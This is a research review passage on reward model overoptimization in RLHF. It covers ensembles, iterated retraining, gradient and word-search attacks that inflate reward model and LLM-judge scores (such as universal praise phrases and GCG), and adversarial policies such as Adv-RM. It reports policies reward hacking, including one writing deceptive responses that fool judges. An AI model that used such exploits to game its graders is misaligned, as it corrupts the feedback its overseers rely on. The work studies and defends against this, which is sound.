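If an exploit depends on accidents in one network's weights, a second network trained on the same data should often not score it highly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles of five proxies. The five had the same pretraining, data and settings and differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and in some experiments Coste and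 colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

They tried three ways to combine the scores. One took the mean, one took the lowest of the five, and one took the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i(x,y)-\bar R(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of proxies, $\bar R$ is their mean score, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Under the lowest-score rule, a bad response gets a high reward only if all five proxies overrate it.

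For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats), overoptimization disappeared under both the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty. With noisy labels, overoptimization persisted under the plain mean, which a single proxy can raise by scoring an answer far too high. So a good share of the errors that best-of-n exploits are fragile enough that training the proxy with a new random seed removes them.

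Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two conservative rules reduced it but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, which hurt performance. Without a penalty, the policy apparently moved far enough from the initial model to find text that all five proxies overrated.

However, five proxies that share their pretraining are not very independent. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

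Optimizing against one reward model increased its disagreement with the others. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models that shared its pretraining rated the winner somewhat lower than it did, and models with different pretraining rated it much lower. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant dialogue. During PPO, the policy became tuned to the particular reward model that trained it, and the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

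Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles with varied fine-tuning, but neither prevented every exploit. Summarization policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. One published reply was wordy and didn't answer the question, yet every reward model in the ensemble scored it above average. Eisenstein and colleagues may have found more of these shared errors than Coste and colleagues partly because they used human preference data. Coste and colleagues used synthetic labels from a gold model, which don't reproduce all the habits of human raters.

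The errors that survive an ensemble resemble the padding that Singhal and colleagues measured. They are readable, and most likely arise because every reward model learns the same pattern from the comparisons and extends it too far. The errors that an ensemble removes are more like adversarial examples in that they depend on the details of one network, but they need not be gibberish. In one case from Eisenstein and colleagues, the error specific to one reward model was to give an off-topic response a high score.

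An error that several reward models share can still be adversarial, since adversarial images also transfer between networks. Go provides a closer parallel. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a policy that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The policy won 97% of its games, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same exploit transferred to two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, so reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent had found a flaw that separately built networks shared. An exploit that works on several reward models could also be a flaw of this kind rather than a bias in the labels.

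### Refreshing the reward model

Everything so far assumes a frozen reward model. Developers can instead keep retraining it on new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, as Christiano and colleagues did. If the errors arise because the policy drifts beyond the reward model's training data, a few rounds should fix most of them. But if the reward model has many adversarial examples, the policy may just move from one to the next.

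Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, and suppose the coefficients stay constant and distances add up. The total gain is then $k$ times the gain from a distance of $d/k$:

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)+\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$$

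Refreshing adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ and does not change the ordinary loss to noise. The benefit is logarithmic in $k$, so the second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each of the four rounds used fresh simulated labels for responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

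Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant tested. The average scores also made the proxies look better than they were. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point.

The most reliable variant started each round from the original policy instead of the one trained in the previous round. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint never recovered once they had overoptimized. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with retrained reward models, because long training had left their responses with too little variety to give the retrained models better answers to reward.

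A cheaper idea is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to the ones that resemble what the policy now writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that a reward model of limited capacity fits the starting policy's responses best. Even unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't make it the best fit for a later policy's responses. So they weight each comparison by

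$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ the chosen and rejected responses. After each retraining they also measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold model scored the policy's summary above the reference 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. It is less clear that correcting the reward model caused the improvement. In a single-seed comparison, moving the reference point of the KL penalty produced about two thirds of the gain without any change to the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a comparison that had become $e^{100}$ times likelier counted only about 10% more. Reweighting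 also cannot correct a reward model's scores for kinds of text that are missing from its data. If the starting policy never produced gibberish, none of the old comparisons label gibberish as bad.

Other methods let the reward model change continuously. Huang and colleagues, who reported the policy that learned to apologize, feed the policy's internal states to the reward model during training so that the reward model can adapt. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) retrains the reward model on failures found by a second policy that searches for them.

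### Does fragility cost only extra labels?

The FAR.AI essay argues that even if fresh labels repair a reward model, it matters whether the policy's exploits count as adversarial. The policy's objective rewards exploiting the reward model, and the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them.

A critic disputed this in an exchange with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, arguing that a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, and that each batch of human labels allows a bit more optimization before the next batch is needed. A fragile reward model would then only make training less sample-efficient. The critic added that sample efficiency seemed fine in practice and appeared to improve as models grew.

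Gleave accepted much of this for standard RLHF with repeated human feedback. He thought that at worst the policy would move from one adversarial example to another and be useless, which is probably not dangerous. But he thought the number of labels needed could be enormous. It might grow linearly if labeling one exploit also corrects the reward model on similar ones, and exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one at a time. He added that networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples even though researchers have deliberately trained on them for years, so there is little reason to expect RLHF to do better by accident.

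The comparison with adversarial training is fair. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which an ordinary policy update, once overoptimization has set in, also moves toward responses that the reward model gets wrong. The policy then acts as the attacker in adversarial training even though its objective is unchanged, and its responses are useful new training data for the reward model.

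How the cost grows is partly an empirical matter. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain $\Delta$ that a set of comparisons can support:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread in quality among responses, and $p$ the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. Each additional nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

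Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score that each proxy could deliver grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. This looks like Gleave's exponential case. But the proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so labels give no information about responses outside the comparisons. The comparisons in the experiment also came only from the starting policy, and the optimization was best-of-n or reweighting of its samples. The critic meant fresh labels for the responses that a policy has learned to write, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

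The four rounds of Wolf and colleagues are closer to the case in dispute, and they mostly support the critic. A few thousand new comparisons removed most of the overoptimization, which would be surprising if each exploit needed its own correction. Gleave had suggested that if reward models generalized badly enough, developers might as well drop them and train the policy directly on human feedback. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that several methods of that kind, tested with simulated human choices, were not competitive with alternating updates to a reward model and a policy. Both results are evidence that reward models generalize from labeled responses to others.

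The same experiments support Gleave on another point. He worried that a period of rewarding bad behavior could have a lasting effect on a policy, and he proposed rolling the policy back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the reward model changed. The critic doubted that occasional training on adversarial examples would much affect how a policy generalizes. Wolf and colleagues found that starting over was the most reliable option and that overoptimized policies were hard to rescue. The damage in their experiments was a loss of variety, which new labels alone didn't undo. That is much less sinister than what Gleave had in mind, which was a policy that learns to fool its overseers.

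Gleave's last concern was tasks that people can't judge, or can't judge quickly enough. A policy learning to outperform people may need far more training than one learning to imitate them, and its exploits may be too complicated for a labeler to recognize. Experiments with a gold reward model can't address this concern, because the gold model labels every response immediately and its labels are correct by definition.

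## Searching the text directly

An attacker can get a high score without training a policy, by changing some of the words in a response and keeping any change that raises the score. This kind of input search, which also produces adversarial images, sometimes exposes much stranger errors in a reward model than training does. But many of the texts it finds are readable, and others barely raise the score.

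### Why gradients help less with text

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score changes smoothly as those numbers change. The score therefore has a gradient, as it does for an image. But moving an embedding slightly along the gradient gives numbers that match no token, so the attacker has to jump to the embedding of a different token. For replacing the token at position $i$ with token $v$, the gradient gives only an estimate of the change in score:

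$$\Delta r\approx (e_v-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} r$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_v$ are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. The estimate is accurate for very small changes to an embedding but can be badly wrong for a change as large as swapping one token for another.

Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find prompts that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. GCG starts from an arbitrary string of fixed length, as *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it. Each step computes the gradient, picks the most promising replacements for every token, runs the model on strings containing them and keeps the string that does best. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) covers attacks on judges that answer yes or no. Its shortlist has 256 replacements per position, and each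 attempt tests 128 strings per step for up to 50 steps.

The results depend heavily on how long the search runs. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited rejected responses until they outscored the preferred ones. They tried 256 versions per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 versions per response, and found that models could look more robust than they were when the search tried fewer versions. A failed search, like a healthy training run, is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no such errors.

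### The highest-scoring strings

For very short responses, an attacker can score every possibility instead of using gradients to search. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One of these, a 2-billion-parameter model, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, including fragments of code, emoji and control tokens. Its highest-scoring answers were words such as "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE". Because the search was exhaustive, no single token of gibberish scores higher than these on this prompt.

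For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to maximize the reward model's score. On the same prompt, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, and the same word between pairs of asterisks, which chatbots use to mark bold type, scored 9.05. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that nearly 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. The error is large, but the text is very readable and resembles the formulaic formats that Eisenstein and colleagues' assistants learned through ordinary training.

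When the prompt allowed more than one word, the search produced stranger text. Starting from a row of x's, it produced garbled text resembling a greeting card, which praised "authentic Love", signed off with "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. Starting from a sensible sentence saying the question was subjective, it produced a garbled version of the same opinion, which scored 9.34. Strings of programming tokens scored lowest, around −16, and the search found them only when Christian and colleagues set it to minimize the score.

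These texts fall between readable and non-linguistic. They are obviously broken, but they are on topic and consist mostly of ordinary words. Christian and colleagues think their lack of grammar probably distinguishes them from what a fine-tuned language model would write. GCG also swaps tokens without adding any, so it can't exploit a bias toward length.

They searched for each string on a single prompt, though answers that called the question subjective scored well for both the best and the worst thing ever. They didn't test whether the strings transfer, but they had all ten reward models rank the same list of about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, where 1 means an identical order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. "Sports bra" is a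 readable answer, but its first place seems to come from a quirk of one model.

### Phrases that raise the score of any text

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a single phrase that would raise the score of any text. Their targets were ordinary language models prompted to grade text from 1 to 5, not trained reward models. They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, without using gradients. They appended each word from an English word list to 40 machine-written news summaries or 24 machine-written dialogue replies, kept the word that raised the average score most, and repeated this until the phrase had four words.

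Adding four words raised the average score of new summaries from 3.73 to 4.74, and of new dialogue replies from 2.93 to 4.63. A summary with the phrase attached ranked first of 16 almost every time. The phrases were mostly rare words of praise strung together without grammar. A person can understand the words and guess why they work, but nobody would mistake them for part of a good summary.

The phrases worked across texts by design, but they didn't always transfer to other judges. The summary phrase raised the average score given by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 3.74 to 4.44, but slightly lowered the scores given by GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The dialogue phrases transferred better, particularly when the judges graded how well a reply continued the conversation.

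Raina and colleagues also tried to improve the phrases with GCG, but it made little difference to some and made others worse. The average rank of an attacked summary, where 1 is best, went from 1.03 to 2.42. The phrases had little room to improve, so this isn't a fair test of gradients in general, but it shows that a gradient-based search can do worse than trying words one at a time.

The attack largely failed when the judge had to choose between two texts, raising the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggested this was because a phrase has to push the verdict in opposite directions depending on which text comes first. But the judge was hardly easier to fool when they fixed the order, so this can't be the full explanation. The result matters for reward models because they learn from comparisons but score each response alone, as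 the more vulnerable judges do.

However, UniEval, a model fine-tuned to grade summaries, was much harder to fool than the prompted judges. Raina and colleagues ran the same search against it and found only some weakness in its fluency score. The resulting phrases look like arbitrary English words and contain no praise, which makes them closer to classic adversarial inputs, but they mostly didn't work.

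### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Some errors can be found without any search. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 fixed transformations to RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The transformations included paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and wrapping everything in quotation marks. Most changed both responses in the same way, so the ranking should have stayed the same. But accuracy fell for the ten leading reward models, which ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and in many cases it fell below chance.

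In RewardBench's math problems, the better solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the worse one always puts it under a heading. One transformation swapped the two formats and could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, which showed that the model had been using the format as a shortcut.

All of these rewrites are readable, or at least recognizable as ordinary text with typos. They apply to many prompts, and both large and small models have the weakness, to different degrees. The most accurate of seven conventional reward models was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations. Not every flipped ranking is an exploit in the sense used here, because a ranking can flip when the good response loses points, which doesn't help raise a policy's own score.

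The errors also seem to have a common cause. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently:

$$\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

On ordinary chat, the average loss of accuracy fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The penalty involved only paraphrases, yet the loss from all other transformations also fell, from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Such a large improvement from paraphrases alone suggests that the weaknesses don't each need a separate correction. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original chat examples by about 3 points.

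Searching for harmful edits, rather than choosing them in advance, makes the damage accumulate. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped characters or synonyms one after another. Their simplest attack kept an edit if it lowered the better response's score or raised the worse one's. As the edits accumulated, accuracy fell for every reward model they tried, from 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, though it fell less for the larger ones. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting dialogues to sound more positive made a reward model disagree with human preferences more often, a weakness that appears in readable text and is closely related to flattery.

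### Letting a language model propose the words

GCG can propose any token, however unnatural it would be in context. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, instead restricted the search to tokens that a language model considers likely. To find bad responses with high scores, they first trained a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tended to write bad responses. At each position, this policy lists its $k$ most probable next tokens, and the search picks the token $v$ that maximizes

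$$r(x,[y_{<i},v])+\alpha\log\pi_{-}(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far and $\pi_{-}$ is the policy trained on reversed labels. The first term is the reward model's score for the unfinished response, and the second favors fluent text. A mirror-image version of the search looks for good responses that score too low.

They tested the method, called REFORM, on 7-billion-parameter reward models and two datasets about helpfulness and safety. A second language model checked that the good responses were still good and the bad ones still bad. REFORM was better at finding underrated good responses than two baselines that didn't use the reward model: random edits, and prompting a language model to change a chosen attribute. It was only about as good as the baselines at finding overrated bad responses, which are the ones that matter for overoptimization. Random edits found these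 too, so overrated bad responses can't have been very rare.

REFORM's search allows little besides readable text, so the readable examples it finds don't show that the reward models lacked stranger errors. The search also starts again for each prompt and is guided by one particular reward model, so its success is not evidence that the examples transfer to other prompts or reward models. Pathmanathan and Huang did use such examples to improve the reward model. They generated variants of 5% of the training pairs, added those that the reward model got wrong to its training data with the correct labels, and retrained it. The retrained model was more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and no less accurate on ordinary pairs.

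The restriction to likely tokens probably explains more than the choice between editing text and training weights. *AdvJudge-Zero* compares the perplexity of strings found by GCG with that of strings sampled from a language model's own predictions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each position. GCG's strings had perplexities of a million to a hundred million, and the sampled ones had perplexities of 1 to 100. A three-token string with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of one in a million, so a long training run could produce it. At a perplexity of ten million, the probability is $10^{-21}$, so training could not realistically produce the string unless it got there in stages.

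This is why *AdvJudge-Zero* treats the sampled strings as the more realistic model of what a trained policy would find. Input search finds readable errors when it draws on likely tokens or a short list of hand-written changes, so it isn't inherently extreme. Weight training can also produce extreme attacks, since Zhang and colleagues trained policies that attack reward models with gibberish.

### Both searches on the same grader

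Comparisons between these attacks and ordinary training are usually indirect, because the targets differ. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both against the same three process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a math problem instead of the response as a whole. Two were Skywork models, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so the researchers used the last step's score as the solution's score. The third was a Qwen model trained to locate the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score.

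For the input search, Tiwari and colleagues took flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and looked for one set of up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the score of every solution. They started with a blend of many possible tokens at each position, improved the blend with gradients, and gradually narrowed it to a single token. They then added the same tokens to flawed solutions from the 2025 competition.

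| Process reward model | Average score without added tokens | Average score with added tokens | Change on 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 (100 tokens) | +0.619 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.352 (50 tokens) | +0.070 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.437 (100 tokens) | −0.042 |

The attack was very effective on the smallest model, weak on the larger Skywork model and counterproductive on Qwen. Where it worked, the tokens were mostly connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. A reader would recognize them as typical of a math solution, though they don't form an argument. The same tokens worked across problems, and the score stayed high when they were changed slightly. Tiwari and colleagues describe the region around them as a wide peak, which differs from an isolated pocket.

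For the other search, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, using only the process reward model's score. The policy's responses were natural text and their scores rose above 0.9, but it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. About 43% of the gain in reward came from style. Training against Skywork produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against Qwen produced responses that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing.

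On the Qwen model, policy training found a readable exploit where token search found nothing. Tiwari and colleagues present token search as a way to establish the worst case, but here it didn't. The comparison isn't quite even, because token search could only add to a flawed solution, while the policy could leave the flawed step out. With Qwen, the lowest step score determines the total, so a flawed step that remains can keep the total low whatever is added.

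This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it concerns graders of math solutions. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a reward model trained on general human preferences. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* compares a trained policy with synonym substitution, but that policy was trained to find the reward model's errors.

Indirect evidence suggests that input search and policy training exploit some of the same reward model errors. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of attacks, including token swaps guided by gradients, simple typos, irrelevant sentences inserted into responses and small changes to the embeddings. Policies trained against these reward models then engaged in less reward hacking. If the two searches exploited unrelated errors, training on the attacks shouldn't have reduced reward hacking. But this adversarial training can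 also make reward models more accurate on ordinary text, which might account for part of the benefit.

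## Policies trained to break a reward model

Editing a response to search for reward model errors sometimes finds stranger ones than training a policy does, but the two methods differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Some researchers have narrowed the possibilities by training policies to attack a frozen reward model. Like any other policy, the attacker searches by updating its own weights and learns only from scores. If it still finds text that ordinary training misses, searching through weights can't explain why ordinary exploits are mild.

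### Rewarding text that a second reward model dislikes

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues turn a policy into an attacker by changing its objective. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. $R_1$ is the target, and low scores from $R_2$ stand in for low quality. With both models' scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the attacker's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

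$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response scoring below this threshold always earns less reward than one scoring above it.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, a response that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model gets a reward of 31, while one that scores 3 on the target and 0 on the second model gets 3. So once a response passes the threshold, lowering the second model's score increases the attacker's reward far more than raising the target's score does. Training therefore favors very bad text that the target scores above average, which isn't necessarily the text it scores highest.

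The initial idea for Adv-RM was to reward any disagreement between the two reward models, but two models can also disagree about what score a good answer deserves. In a simulated experiment, Adv-RM succeeded 92.9% of the time by a strict criterion when the second model had extra weight, but only 16.4% of the time when both models had equal weight. Without the threshold, it never succeeded.

A second reward model can be used to detect bad text only when it disagrees strongly with the first. The correlation between disagreement and a gold reward model's score was −0.70 among the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses from the starting policy.

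### The attacker compared with an overtrained policy

The simulated experiment included an ordinary policy, so the two kinds of training can be compared directly. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labeled the training data for two 8-billion-parameter proxies, which differed only in the order of their training examples. Bukharin and colleagues trained the attacker to target one proxy. They also trained an ordinary policy to maximize a proxy's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

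An attack meets the standard criterion if the proxy scores its response above another response and the gold model scores it below. This can happen by chance when the two responses are similar, so the strict criterion requires the proxy to score the response above the starting policy's average and the gold model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below.

| Method | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | New prompts, standard | New prompts, strict |
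|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overtraining | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Synonym substitution | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker had four tries at each prompt, and the researchers kept the response on which the proxy and the gold model disagreed most. The attacker succeeded on new prompts, which shows that it had learned a general way to fool the proxy. Synonym substitution used many more tries per prompt but rarely changed the meaning enough to make the two models disagree.

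Only the attacker earned reward for low quality. Good and bad answers with the same score earned the ordinary policy the same reward, so it had no incentive to produce the bad ones. The success rate measures how often a policy produces a bad response that the proxy overrates, which was the attacker's whole objective but only a possible side effect of ordinary training. These numbers therefore don't show that ordinary training is about a twelfth as good at finding a reward model's errors.

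Bukharin and colleagues similarly report that the overtrained policy's responses were often good, with only minor quirks such as excessive formatting, and weren't necessarily worse than the starting policy's. This is direct evidence that ordinary overtraining can produce nearly normal writing even when the same kind of reward model has much worse errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

The ordinary policy also trained only briefly, stopping at 150 steps because its best results came after 50. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps against frozen judges that reason before they give a score. They used no KL penalty and did not reward low quality. Scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000, long after a 150-step run would have ended, and then rose much faster. One policy had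 learned to write readable but deceptive responses that got high scores without doing what users asked. These responses also fooled stronger judges than the one used in training, including GPT-4.1.

So a policy can learn a serious exploit without being rewarded for low quality. The policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained against graders of math solutions also did this. Rewarding low quality makes bad responses the goal, so the attacker keeps searching for them after it has found good responses that score well.

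*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also rewards low quality, but measures it without a second reward model. Its attacker writes steps of math solutions, and an algorithm compares each step's words, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The attacker gains a reward only for wrong steps that the target reward model accepts. It gets nothing for wrong steps that the model catches, and loses a point for correct steps. The algorithm can't share a learned bias with the target reward model, as a second reward model might, but it requires a reference solution, which most requests in ordinary RLHF don't have.

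### What three leading reward models overrated

Bukharin and colleagues next attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. These have no gold model, so four people compared about 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced each response. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking response and people preferred the other one.

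| Target | Ordinary overtraining | Adv-RM | A weakness that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20.0% | 100% | Responses that only repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 23.6% | 83.0% | Nonsense in the middle of a long response |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | 17.7% | 78.9% | Responses without punctuation |

The attacker was an 8-billion-parameter policy, far smaller than any of its targets. Training it took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, roughly as much compute as training an ordinary policy. A reward model's size didn't protect it from this kind of attack, though Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxy reward models are less prone to ordinary overoptimization.

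Zhang and colleagues class these attacks as readable. Text without punctuation and a repeated prompt are readable, but the nonsense in the middle of a long response is not language, even if the text around it is. All three weaknesses seem unlikely to come from the labels. People sometimes prefer longer or more flattering answers, but they don't prefer answers that repeat the question. The weaknesses probably come from how the reward models generalize, as with adversarial images, although two of the three are in ordinary language.

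The experiment also tested two language models as judges, and one missed most of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron model. People judged 83% of these attacks successful, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 24% for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted a judge's preference only if it stayed the same when the responses swapped places. But under the same rule, the Llama judge rated 99% and 82% of the attacks on the other two targets successful. The Llama-Nemotron model is built on a Llama model, so the judge may share some of its errors. Bukharin and colleagues warn that attacks can fool judges as well as reward models, which would make the judges' figures too low.

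### Weak transfer

Attacks on one reward model mostly failed on the others. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other at all.

The method partly explains why the attacks didn't transfer. When the target was the Skywork model or the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the second reward model was the 70-billion-parameter one. The attacker was rewarded for text that the 70-billion-parameter model scored poorly, so that text could hardly transfer to it. The reverse case is more informative because attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model used a different, in-house reward model as the second one. Nothing in the objective prevented these attacks from working on the 340-billion-parameter model, but they still failed there.

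This suggests that the errors were specific to individual reward models. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any optimization. They corrupted math solutions in fixed ways and compared how two graders scored them. When they paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Skywork grader typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while the Qwen grader's score barely changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen grader penalized some solutions heavily but missed many others, while the Skywork grader's penalties were generally weaker. Two graders can therefore do well on the same task but miss different errors.

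Adv-RM can't find errors that both of its reward models share, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both models overrate flattery, the attacker gets little reward for flattery, because a high score from the second model counts heavily against it. Adv-RM therefore mainly finds errors that an ensemble could remove, and misses the shared ones that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles.

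### Retraining on the attacker's responses

The attacker's responses are also useful as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary response from the starting policy that the target reward model had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary response as better. Since nearly all the attacks succeeded, they didn't need people to check the labels. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

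The attacker was probably exploiting a small number of broad errors in the reward model, because 1,000 examples could not have covered thousands of unrelated ones. But the result only shows that one kind of attacker could no longer find failures, and a different attack might still succeed. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made policies trained on the reward model worse. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the attacker's responses, which suggests that a single attacker finds a few weaknesses and uses them repeatedly.

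The retrained reward models also worked better in ordinary training. With real preference data, policies trained against them kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps. In the simulated experiment, the gold score peaked only slightly higher but fell much less afterward. The retrained model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.3 for a conventional one, so it wasn't much more accurate on ordinary text. This makes the result easier to interpret than the similar one from Tamber and colleagues, where greater accuracy might have explained part of the benefit. The procedure used about three times as much computing as conventional RLHF.

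In the simulated experiment, most of the attacker's responses were among the worst few percent by gold score, while the overtrained policy's responses often read well. Yet labeling the attacker's responses as bad also delayed the decline from ordinary overoptimization, which is some evidence that the two failures have a common cause. One explanation is that both kinds of policy benefit from scores that the original comparisons did not determine.

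Text from a deliberate attacker may not be necessary, however. One baseline in the experiment added comparisons with responses from other prompts, which are fluent but off topic. Bukharin and colleagues call this baseline quite strong, though training was still less stable than with Adv-RM. So part of the benefit may come from training the reward model on almost any unfamiliar bad response, and the rest from choosing responses that it currently overrates.

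### Does the retraining reduce ordinary exploits?

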